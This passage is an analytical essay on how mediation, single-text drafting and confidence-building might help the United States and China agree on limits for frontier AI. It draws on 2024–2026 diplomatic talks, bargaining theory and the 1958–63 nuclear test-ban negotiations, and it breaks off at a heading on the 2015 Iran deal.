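# Mediation, single-text drafting and confidence-building: what past international negotiations suggest for an agreement on frontier AI

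## What an agreement on frontier AI would have to settle, and where talks stand

Mediation, single-text drafting and confidence-building are techniques diplomats use to help distrustful governments reach agreement. A mediator is a third party who helps others reach terms but cannot impose them. In single-text drafting, a third party keeps one draft and revises it in response to the sides' criticism until they need only accept or reject it. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, advance notices and visits by observers, lower the fear of surprise without limiting what either side can do. Governments have used these techniques, with mixed results, in talks on weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and the climate. Some of them might also help the United States and China agree on limits for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building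 them.

The case for talks rests on dangers that cross borders. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) pointed out that frontier models had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon match them. Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, argued that people can misuse such a model anywhere, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen.

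### Terms borrowed from arms control

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), defined arms control as every kind of military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less violent if it comes, or less costly to prepare for. This includes a phone line between capitals as well as a ceiling on missiles. Two states can agree to such measures without disarming or ending their rivalry, because they can still share an interest in avoiding war. The definition fits AI fairly well, except that frontier models are mostly commercial products, so limiting them would reduce revenue as well as military advantage.

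A treaty is a written agreement that binds states in international law. Diplomats sometimes divide the terms between two treaties. A framework convention sets out aims, creates institutions and obliges its members to keep meeting. A protocol, which states join separately, adds the numbers and deadlines. Governments can therefore sign the convention before they know how much they are willing to give up, and they can also choose never to join a protocol.

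Many large negotiations run on the consensus rule, under which a decision passes only if no participating state formally objects, so a single government can block it. Verification means how parties check that others are keeping an agreement. Much of the early work happens in track two, diplomats' name for unofficial talks between experts or former officials, who can propose ideas without committing a government to them. Singer convenes such talks between American and Chinese AI specialists.

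### What could be limited, and whom a limit would bind

The most measurable proposal is a cap on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A cap would forbid any training run above a chosen number. The European Union's AI Act already has a milder rule, which lets developers train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP but gives them extra duties if they do. Compute appeals to negotiators because very large runs need many chips, in buildings that draw a lot of power, and outsiders have some hope of noticing those. But researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute, so a fixed cap would allow stronger models every year.

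Governments could instead require tests before release. Singer compares these to the crash tests a car must undergo before it can be sold, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because AI tests are new and mostly unstandardised in both countries, and models keep changing after release as developers update them and users discover new abilities. In an opinion piece for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss developers' duties before release. A duty to test limits nothing by itself, because someone must still decide what happens to a model that fails.

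A pause would stop training above some level, for a fixed time or until developers met agreed conditions. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The laboratories did not pause. A pause between states would be hard for both sides to accept, because the country behind would have to agree to stay behind, and the country ahead could lose its lead if the other cheated.

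The narrowest limits concern particular uses, and the standard example is a ban on letting an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Even the scope of such a ban is unclear. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article of May 2026, presents the views of several Chinese scholars. One of them, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic. Sun wants China and the United States to agree on specific red lines, and then to bring in Britain, France and Russia.

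Whichever limit the two governments chose, the companies that train the models would have to carry it out. These include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Each government would need laws or licences to bind its own developers, who can also make promises among themselves without a treaty. An agreement would cover military laboratories only if its drafters included them. No agreement would bind criminals or terrorists who had a copied model, and keeping powerful models out of their hands has been an American aim in the talks.

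### Three obstacles

Each side hides what it would accept. Suppose the United States and China both want advance notice of very large training runs. Privately, the United States would settle for 30 days and China would give as many as 60, so any figure in between would leave both better off than no agreement. But neither knows the other's reservation point, the worst terms it would accept rather than have no agreement, and each has a reason to bluff. If the United States opens by asking for 120 days and China by offering 10, both may leave believing that no deal is possible.

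Public red lines give a negotiator only some help in judging what the other side would really refuse, because a side that was bluffing would publish them too. Singer rejects any "chips for safety" bargain, in which the United States would relax its export controls on advanced AI chips in return for Chinese safety commitments. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, another of the scholars in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, says that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into frameworks defined by the United States alone. Neither Singer nor Cai speaks for a government.

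Each side also fears that the other will cheat, and this fear can sink a deal even when both know exactly what the other would accept. Let *B* be what a state gains, compared with having no agreement, when both sides keep a limit. Let *L* be what it loses if it keeps the limit while the other secretly breaks it, and *p* the chance that this happens. If one treats the choice as a plain bet, signing makes sense only when

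(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*, which is the same as *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If *L* is ten times *B*, the state should refuse unless it puts the chance of secret cheating below one in eleven. Much of the dispute over AI agreements is about the size of *L*. Someone who believes that a lead of a few months in AI could decide a war or the course of a century will want to be nearly certain that nobody is cheating before signing, while someone who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, can tolerate a good deal of doubt. *L* also depends on the response window, the time a state has to act after it discovers that another is secretly breaking the agreement.

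Inspection is the obvious remedy, but it can expose secrets, which is the third obstacle. If *S* is the damage from that exposure, the state now signs only if (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* − *S* is above zero. In an invented example, *B* is 10 and *L* is 100. Without inspectors, *p* is 20 per cent and the result is 8 − 20, or −12, so the state refuses. Inspectors bring *p* down to 5 per cent, which gives 9.5 − 5, or 4.5, before subtracting *S*. If *S* is more than 4.5, the state still refuses, even though neither government may have intended to cheat.

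This problem is worse for AI than it was for some weapons. An inspector who counts missiles learns little about how to build one, but a trained model is a file that a thief can copy, and it sits on the machines an inspector would examine. Engineers have proposed ways to check on chips without reading what runs on them. The problem arises even in talks about testing. Singer wants the two countries to compare how they organise "red teams", the testers who try to make a model misbehave, but would forbid them to explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data or to share the specialist knowledge they feed into models in fields like biology.

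### The official talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US-China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024 under President Joe Biden, produced little. By Singer's account, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted the export controls on chips lifted. This is an American account, but if it is right, the talks failed before any bargaining began because the delegations had prepared to discuss different subjects.

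Six months later, the two governments made their only substantive commitment on AI so far. President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Commerce, describes the meeting from the Chinese side. The commitment required little of either government, since neither had announced any wish to hand that decision to a machine and no outsider can check whether one has. It did show that the two could agree on a statement about AI, but they then held no formal talks on AI risks for about two years.

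President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 ended the freeze. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up a dialogue between governments, but did not give its scope. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had asked for something broader, a "race to the top" on safety in which both countries would "check brakes before setting off".

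Bessent's eight weeks ended in July without a session. That month Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators saw the American interest in talks as a sign that Washington feared it was losing the race, and that they expected Washington to tighten its controls further. The first session did not take place until September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington, and was part of the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. AI safety is therefore now discussed in the same channel as tariffs, which gives it regular meetings and senior officials but also puts it alongside the export-control dispute that had helped to spoil the Geneva talks.

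At the Washington summit, which closed on 25 September, the United States and China decided to continue their dialogue on AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House published its version as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the State Council published the Chinese version. The passages from each in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match almost word for word, and both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits". But the Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026". The American version also calls the technology "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use this name, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)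 noted, but Beijing continued to use "AI".

In May, Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, had raised the worry that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The incident channel addresses that worry. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November, the governments had still not said who would staff it.

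Xi and Trump already disagreed on the larger question of rules for AI. According to the Chinese account of the talks, cited in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Trump resisted new curbs.

They repeated these positions in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Trump told the leaders that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and that the United States would not allow anything to "control and stifle" it. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he ruled out. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on the White House press pool, reports that he opposed "robust" regulation, while the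 Turkish agency Anadolu, whose headline appears in EconoTimes' *Trump Opposes ‘Globalist Regulation’ of AI at APEC Summit in China* (2026), uses the word "globalist". Opposition to "robust" regulation would extend to strict American law, whereas opposition to "globalist" regulation would leave room for such law and perhaps for a deal between two governments. Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), but also urged APEC's members to use more AI.

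The United States and China are closer than their speeches suggest, mainly because so little has been proposed. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should let the two countries exchange good practice in testing models before release and keep human judgment in command. In their public statements on the talks, neither government has proposed a compute cap or a pause. Xiao calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and Singer says much the same of a grand bargain, so specialists on both sides who favour talks are asking for something narrow.

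It is unclear whether the session due in November took place. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met, Caixin still described the session as set for that month, and by early December neither government appears to have announced that it had happened. The two sides may have combined it with other meetings, as they did in September, or postponed it.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit, which Trump is hosting at his golf club near Miami. Neither ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) nor Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) mentions any plan to take up AI there. The presidents will have other matters to discuss, including their trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, and the unresolved dispute over American restrictions on AI chips.

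## What mediators do and when they can help

The United States and China have so far discussed AI without a mediator. A mediator could help most with hidden reservation points, the worst terms each side would accept but doesn't reveal. It could do less about secret cheating or leaked secrets, which are mainly problems for inspectors and engineers.

Zartman and Touval (1985) explained in *International Mediation* that mediation requires both adversaries to accept the mediator, who does not use force or set out to help one side win. Diplomats call the more modest task of helping adversaries communicate "good offices". A mediator also suggests compromises and bargains with each side over them. Arbitration goes further, because the parties promise in advance to accept the arbitrator's verdict.

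Chairing a meeting is a different job from mediating, although a chair may end up mediating, and a chair who also drafts the text can have considerable power. Much the same is true of the secretariats of international organisations. In *International Environmental Negotiation*, a report on eight sets of environmental talks, Spector (1992) observed that secretariats do much of what mediators do, such as summarising proceedings and comparing national positions. But a secretariat normally mediates only when member states ask it to, so it often cannot step in when it thinks the time is right.

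### Messages, proposals and pressure

Zartman and Touval distinguished three roles for mediators, based on eight case studies. A "communicator" carries messages between governments that cannot talk directly, or that would look weak if they offered a concession in person. A "formulator" thinks of terms the parties have missed. In the 1979 talks on Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the white government's side wanted a constitution that protected it, and the African nationalists wanted a free election. Lord Carrington, the British foreign secretary, suggested that one agreement could contain both.

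A mediator acting as a "manipulator" changes what the parties stand to gain or lose. Henry Kissinger, as US secretary of state, offered the white Rhodesians economic aid. The Soviet Union, mediating between India and Pakistan in 1966, threatened to withdraw some of its support for India at the United Nations. Such leverage is limited because threats cause resentment and a mediator can use a reward only once. Zartman and Touval concluded that a mediator's leverage comes mostly from the parties' own need for a way out, which a mediator can make more urgent but cannot create. Few outsiders could reward or punish the United States and China enough to change their minds about AI, so an outside mediator would have to rely mostly on carrying messages and making proposals.

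Mediators usually want something for themselves. A medium-sized state can gain prestige and influence, which may be one reason Qatar and Türkiye are mediating more often, a trend described in *Constructing the Legitimacy of Mediators* (Stroup, 2026). Governments will tolerate a mediator's self-interest, and even its closeness to their enemy, if they think it can help secure an agreement. The United States accepted Algeria as a go-between in the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979–81 because the Algerians could reach people close to Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader. Pakistan accepted the Soviet Union as a mediator in 1966 partly because the Soviets were close enough to India to bring India into an agreement.

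### Ripeness

A good proposal can fail for years and then succeed almost unchanged. Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, attributes this to timing. He argues that serious negotiation begins only when both sides believe they are in a "mutually hurting stalemate", a deadlock that is painful for each and that neither can escape by escalating. Both must also think a negotiated way out is possible, though they need not have a particular solution in mind. These conditions depend on the parties' perceptions, so a deadlock that looks obvious to outsiders does not lead to serious negotiation until the leaders see it too.

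Chester Crocker, an American diplomat, spent much of the 1980s mediating an agreement for Cuban troops to leave Angola and South African troops to leave Namibia. In a memoir, he wrote that the conflict became ripe for settlement in the second half of 1987. Fighting in southern Angola then intensified, and by the following summer it had ended in a draw.

Crocker published that judgement in 1992, after the talks had succeeded. Critics say the whole theory relies on hindsight in the same way, because analysts call a conflict ripe if it has been settled and unripe if it has not. Zartman replies that researchers can look for ripeness without knowing the outcome, by checking casualties and costs, leaders' complaints that things cannot go on, and remarks suggesting that the other side might be willing to make a deal. Zartman admits that the theory cannot predict when a ripe moment will arrive.

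The reply is only partly convincing. Zartman excludes talks that governments enter only to rest, rearm or satisfy outsiders, and concedes that sincere and insincere motives can be hard to tell apart at the start. A defender of the theory can therefore dismiss a case that does not fit by saying it was not a real negotiation. Ripeness is still useful as a list of things to look for, but a mediator who waited for proof of it might wait too long.

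AI does poorly on that list. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly described their competition as a stalemate, let alone a painful one. But the expectation of pain can be enough. In Zartman's reading, the parties who negotiated the end of white rule in South Africa between 1990 and 1994 acted mainly from fear of a coming catastrophe. A mediator can sometimes make the parties aware of such a danger. Spector credits Maurice Strong, who led the 1972 Stockholm conference on the environment, with creating a ripe moment by opening meetings with a list of marine pollutants ranked by severity.

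### Bargaining over inspections

Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed in principle to let inspectors into data centres and are arguing about how often. A demands 12 inspections a year but would accept 6. B offers 3 but would accept 9. Both would accept any number from 6 to 9, but neither wants to move first. If A came down to 8, B might decide to wait for 5.

A mediator who hears both sides' real limits in confidence knows that a deal is possible, and telling them only that might keep them from walking out. The mediator can then propose 7 or 8 as its own idea, without revealing what either side would have accepted. If the talks still fail, neither state has publicly conceded anything.

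This works only if the states tell the mediator the truth, and each has a reason not to. Suppose the mediator splits the difference between the limits it hears. If A honestly reports a minimum of 6 and B honestly reports a maximum of 9, the result is 7.5 inspections a year, or 15 over two years. If A claims that it cannot go below 8 and B is honest, the result rises to 8.5. If B claims that it cannot go above 7 and A is honest, it falls to 6.5. But if both exaggerate, the mediator hears a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 7, and concludes that no deal is possible. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) makes the general point that a state with a reason to bluff its rival has the same reason to bluff any mediator whom the rival believes.

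A better rule cannot remove the problem entirely. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own price limit and cannot be sure that a trade would benefit both. They proved that if both can walk away and no outsider adds money, no procedure can guarantee a trade every time one would benefit both. A mediator's method is one such procedure, so the result applies to mediation too.

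In the standard example, the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Perfect bargaining would produce an average gain of 1/6. The best achievable procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4, which gives an average gain of 9/64, or about 84 per cent of what was possible. The trades that fail are those with the least to gain, but they make up about 44 per cent of all worthwhile trades.

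In the inspection case, the number of inspections takes the place of the price. Suppose that each state thinks the other's limit could be anything from 0 to 12, and that the mediator still splits the difference. If each expects the other to exaggerate sensibly, A, whose real minimum is 6, does best to report 7. B, whose real maximum is 9, also does best to report 7, so they just manage to agree. If B's real maximum were 8, it would report about 6.3 and the talks would fail, even though 6, 7 or 8 inspections would be acceptable to both.

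A mediator who can add money or other rewards can rescue some of these deals, which is a formal argument for the manipulator's role. Unlike the buyer and seller, real negotiators can also trade one issue against another. Even so, a mediator's honest effort does not guarantee success. Fey and Ramsay's *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* shows a similar result for war. Under fairly weak conditions, no form of bargaining that leaves states free to refuse can eliminate the risk of a costly war.

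### Whom the parties believe

After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig tried to mediate. Haig sent an envoy to warn General Leopoldo Galtieri, Argentina's ruler, that Britain would fight unless the two sides reached a settlement. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In June 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia over Kosovo, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, where the Russians warned the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms.

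Kydd argues that the difference lay in what each mediator wanted. Haig sympathised with Britain, so he had reason to give the same warning even if it were false. Russia sided with Serbia, so the Serbs could assume that Russia would have told them if NATO was bluffing.

More surprisingly, a neutral mediator in Kydd's model has the same trouble as Haig. In the inspection talks, a mediator who only wants a signature has a reason to tell A that B will not go above 7, whatever B's real limit, because B is more likely to accept a modest demand. A knows this and ignores the advice. A mediator who shares A's wish for many inspections would tell A to hold out for 9 if that were safe, so A can believe this mediator's claim that B will accept no more than 7. But the bias must not be extreme, because a mediator who cared about inspections even more than A did might encourage A to hold out when it should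 settle.

The two cases illustrate the argument but don't prove it. Kydd acknowledges that another scholar doubts both that Russia was still on Milosevic's side and that the threat of invasion mattered much. Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988 offers some statistical support. It found that a state challenging the status quo did worse when the mediator was its ally, which fits the idea that mediators get concessions mainly from their friends.

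Building trust requires a different kind of mediator. When each side doubts that the other will keep its word, assurances from a partisan mediator are not very credible. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) finds that in a single encounter a mediator can vouch for the parties only if it cares about the issue, holds a moderate position on it and does not find conflict too costly. A mediator that wants only cooperation fails, presumably because it would vouch for anyone. "Unbiased" in this setting therefore means moderate but not indifferent. A mediator with a reputation for honesty to protect can still build trust if it is slightly biased or indifferent.

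Svensson (2013) warns against a simple yes-or-no answer on mediator bias. In an AI negotiation, for example, China might believe a friendly government that said the United States would never accept fewer than a certain number of inspections. But the United States would give little weight to that government's assurance that China was not secretly training a forbidden model.

### What confidential talks can add

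In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) asked what a neutral mediator could achieve without money, independent information or the power to enforce anything. In their model, two states dispute a prize, and each knows whether it is strong or weak but not whether the other is. Fighting destroys part of the prize, but a strong state still does well by fighting a weak one.

In an invented example, two states dispute a prize worth 100, and fighting would shrink it to 70. A strong state would take all 70 from a weak one, while two equally matched states would get 35 each. Each state has an even chance of being strong. A strong state that doesn't know its rival's strength expects 52.5 from fighting, so it refuses an equal split of the 100. If the states announced their strength to each other, a weak one would be tempted to claim to be strong.

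Now suppose a mediator questions each state in private and follows a plan that both know in advance. If both say they are weak, the mediator proposes an equal split. If only one says it is strong, the mediator proposes 70–30 in that state's favour five times out of eight, and an equal split otherwise. If both say they are strong, the mediator proposes an equal split half the time and abandons the talks the other half, which leads to war.

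When the mediator offers a strong state 50, the state cannot tell whether its rival is strong or weak. The chance that the rival is also strong is 4/7, which makes fighting worth exactly 50 on average, so the state has no reason to refuse. A weak state that pretends to be strong may end up in a war it will lose against a strong rival. It averages 43.75 whether it lies or tells the truth, so it has no reason to lie. War breaks out one time in eight. If the mediator always proposed 70–30 to unequal states, the proposals would reveal who was weak. The mediator would then have to abandon four out of five talks between strong states to deter weak states from lying, and war would break out one time in five.

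Hörner and colleagues proved that the best plan of this type prevents war as often as an arbitrator with the power to enforce a settlement. It also does better than one or two rounds of direct talks when war is destructive enough or the uncertainty is large enough. But the mediator must be willing to quit. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that if nobody believes it will, mediation may achieve no more than the parties could by themselves. A diplomat whose reputation depends on reaching an agreement may find it hard to quit.

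The result also depends on what the states are hiding. In another model, Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for shuttle diplomacy, in which a mediator travels between the parties, over direct talks. Hörner and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the type of secret. States in Fey and Ramsay's model hide how much a war would hurt them, while states in Hörner and colleagues' model hide how likely they are to win it. Both types could matter in AI negotiations, where a government might conceal how much a pause would hurt its economy or how good its unreleased AI systems are. Confidential mediation looks more promising for secrets about unreleased systems, because the quality of those systems affects what both sides could expect from an unrestrained race.

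*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the model on volunteers, with a computer mediator following the best plan. The volunteers were more honest with the computer than with each other, and in particular more willing to admit weakness, but they reached peace no more often than in direct talks. This was partly because the plan is fragile. If even a few weak players claim to be strong, a strong player offered an equal split is more likely to be facing a weak one, so fighting becomes the better choice. Diplomats also sometimes lie, though they are more experienced than laboratory volunteers.

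### The record in real crises

Mediators took part in 30 per cent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46 per cent of those after 1989, according to the International Crisis Behavior project, a database that many of these studies use. In *Mediating International Crises*, Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003) found that crises with a mediator more often ended in compromise and formal agreement. For civil wars, Barbara Walter estimated in *Committing to Peace* (2002) that governments and rebels were 39 per cent more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator's help.

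Mediated agreements may not last. Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, compared the effects of mediation over time in crises from 1918 to 2001. At first, mediation helped the parties find terms they could both accept. Later, as the mediator's influence faded and the parties' demands changed, the agreement could prove less durable than one they would have reached alone. The mediator's methods also seem to matter. Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006), in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, found that pressure and rewards did most to produce a formal agreement and end the crisis, while simply helping the parties communicate did most to reduce tension afterwards.

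*Sticks and carrots for peace* (2021), by Constantin Ruhe and Iris Volg, re-examined the earlier evidence and challenged the idea that heavy-handed mediation brings a short peace but leads to a later war. Part of the dispute is about whether to measure the risk that a settlement collapses in a given month, if it has held until then, or the share of settlements that still hold after, say, five years. A settlement reached under pressure could become riskier with age and still have a better chance of lasting five years, because it was so much safer at the start. In a reply, *Clarifying the mediation dilemma* (2021), Beardsley agreed that the share still holding makes the trade-off clearer for policymakers, and that gentler mediation did less for lasting peace than the original analysis had suggested, but maintained that the changing monthly risk was still needed to test the theory.

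An AI agreement would have to hold for years, so this dispute matters more here than the evidence on calming a crisis. All of this evidence comes from confrontations in which the parties were fighting or might soon have fought, and peacetime talks about data centres may not follow the same pattern.

Mediation's effect is hard to measure because mediators do not enter conflicts at random. Suppose that mediation had no effect, and that 60 per cent of ripe conflicts ended in agreement but only 20 per cent of unripe ones did. If four-fifths of mediated conflicts were ripe, but only one-fifth of unmediated ones, 52 per cent of mediated conflicts would end in agreement, against 28 per cent of the others. Mediation would then look very effective. If mediators mostly took on the hardest cases, the comparison could instead hide a real benefit. *Mediation, Military and Money* (Rohner, 2022), a review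 of research on outside intervention in wars, notes that researchers have struggled to establish whether mediation itself causes peace.

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who gets a mediator. Wilkenfeld and colleagues also ran simulated crises with volunteers, and mediation made agreement more likely, unlike in the experiment by Casella and colleagues. This may be because Wilkenfeld's mediators were trained in several styles of mediation, while the computer mediator in Casella's experiment could only propose a split or give up.

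## Mediation in nuclear talks: the test ban and Iran

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year, the question used in the invented example above. Scientists, non-aligned governments and a magazine editor all tried to help. Because the dispute was about inspectors and secrets, it resembles a negotiation over AI more closely than most of the armed crises in the mediation databases do.

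### What the scientists could settle

In July and August 1958, experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to work out whether outsiders could check compliance with a test ban. They recommended a worldwide network of 160 to 170 control posts on land, plus about ten ships. Explosions in the air are fairly easy to detect from abroad, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The experts' agreement encouraged the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to open formal talks that October, and all three soon stopped testing.

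New data then undermined the experts' findings. American underground tests that autumn suggested that the experts had misjudged the strength of the signals, and that many more earthquakes than they had thought would resemble a test of a given size. American theorists also calculated that a country violating a ban could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity.

Scientists from both sides met again in November 1959 and failed to agree. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) traces the failure to what each government wanted from the meeting. The Soviet scientists apparently could not sign anything that made the 1958 network look weaker or implied more inspections on Soviet soil. James Fisk, who led the American delegation, insisted its motives were "purely technical". But the US government had asked for the meeting partly because it could not decide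 how much risk of cheating to accept. Opponents of a complete ban hoped a scientific quarrel would discredit it, while supporters hoped the scientists would find a fix.

Better data alone would not have produced a number. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist on the American delegation, told Congress in 1960 that good records of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand, so nobody knew how many occurred in the Soviet Union.

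A simplified example shows why this mattered. Suppose that 60 suspicious tremors occur in a year, that six of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test. Three inspections would have a 28 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 54 per cent chance. If there are 120 suspicious tremors, still six of them tests, seven inspections would have a 31 per cent chance, only slightly better than three inspections among 60 tremors. Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious sites, but they would still face this uncertainty. Many of the American scientists concluded, as the Soviets had argued all along, that the number of inspections was essentially a political question.

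American and Chinese scientists could likewise agree on how reliably an instrument detects a large training run without settling how much undetected cheating a government should tolerate.

### The eight-nation memorandum

Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, first suggested a yearly quota of inspections to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Moscow early in 1959. With a fixed number, the two sides would not have to argue over every tremor. The United States asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. In May 1961 it proposed a sliding scale, with 12 inspections if there were no more than 60 sizeable tremors, one more for every five tremors above that, and a maximum of 20. Days later, in Vienna, Khrushchev told President John F. Kennedy that more than three would be espionage. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September, and in November it rejected international inspection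 altogether.

On 16 April 1962, eight non-aligned members of a new disarmament conference in Geneva offered a compromise. Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) proposed relying mainly on existing national seismic stations. An international commission of scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries, would study the data. If an event remained in doubt, the parties "could invite the Commission to visit their territories".

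Both sides welcomed the memorandum but disagreed about whether that clause obliged the host to invite inspectors. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twelfth Meeting* (1962), the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, argued that inspectors could come only if the host chose to invite them. The American delegate, Arthur Dean, pointed to the next paragraph, which mentions an obligation, and concluded that the host would have to invite them whenever the commission thought a visit essential. Dean complained in the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Eighteenth Meeting* (1962) that inspectors would need "an engraved invitation" under the Soviet reading.

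The Americans were less open-minded about the memorandum than they appeared. In a confidential message of May 1962, the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, the delegation said it had "carefully hedged" its remarks while "creating impression that we too are seriously exploring its potentialities". The delegation had also presented the dispute as a quarrel over what the text meant, which deterred the eight sponsors from explaining what they had meant. The delegation worried that this tactic would fail if the Soviets produced a draft treaty based on the memorandum.

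The vague clause had allowed both sides to accept the sponsors' proposal, and a clear one would probably have driven one side away. But a third party can't use its own text to settle a dispute if it won't say what the text means.

Still, the memorandum softened the Western position. Dean conceded in May that national stations would have a real role, and that the commission, rather than a rival nuclear power, would decide when to call for an inspection. In August the United States and Britain offered two draft treaties, one banning all tests and requiring inspections, the other banning all but underground tests and requiring no inspections. A United Nations record of a later debate contains the fair judgment that the two sides had not used the memorandum entirely as its sponsors intended, but that it had "certainly unfrozen the situation".

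### Three inspections or seven

Pugwash, a series of unofficial conferences that had brought together scientists from both blocs since 1957, helped with a dispute over seismic stations on Soviet territory. The Soviets did not want foreigners running the stations, and the Americans did not trust stations run only by Soviets. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London suggested sealed automatic stations, which would record tremors without a foreign crew. That December, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

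Khrushchev thought he was meeting an American offer. According to his letter, Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean recalled mentioning eight to ten. The Americans came down to seven early in 1963, but Khrushchev would not go above three. The Soviets wanted to settle the number first, while the Americans wanted to start with how large an area inspectors could search and who would be on the teams.

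Norman Cousins, editor of the American magazine *Saturday Review*, visited Khrushchev in April 1963 with a message from Kennedy that the misunderstanding had been an honest one. In *The Improbable Triumvirate* (1972), a memoir of these missions, Cousins recalled that Khrushchev accepted the explanation but felt humiliated. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to agree to three inspections by telling them this would secure a treaty, and he refused to go back and ask them for more. Cousins urged Kennedy to make a fresh start. In a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington on 10 June, Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow.

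Those talks took ten days. On 25 July the three governments initialled a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests because they were the only kind for which the Americans insisted on inspections. Both superpowers went on testing underground for decades, and negotiators did not complete a comprehensive ban until 1996.

A trusted mediator might have proposed five inspections in 1963, but at least one side probably could not have accepted. Khrushchev had already used up his colleagues' goodwill, and Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where even seven inspections had strong critics. American weapons laboratories also wanted to keep testing. If the Soviet maximum really was three and the American minimum was six or seven, no number would have satisfied both.

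So no mediator changed the result on underground tests, though outsiders probably made the partial treaty easier to reach. The non-aligned states kept pressing for a ban and Cousins helped repair relations between the two leaders, but American, British and Soviet negotiators wrote the treaty themselves.

### Oman, the European Union and the 2015 Iran deal

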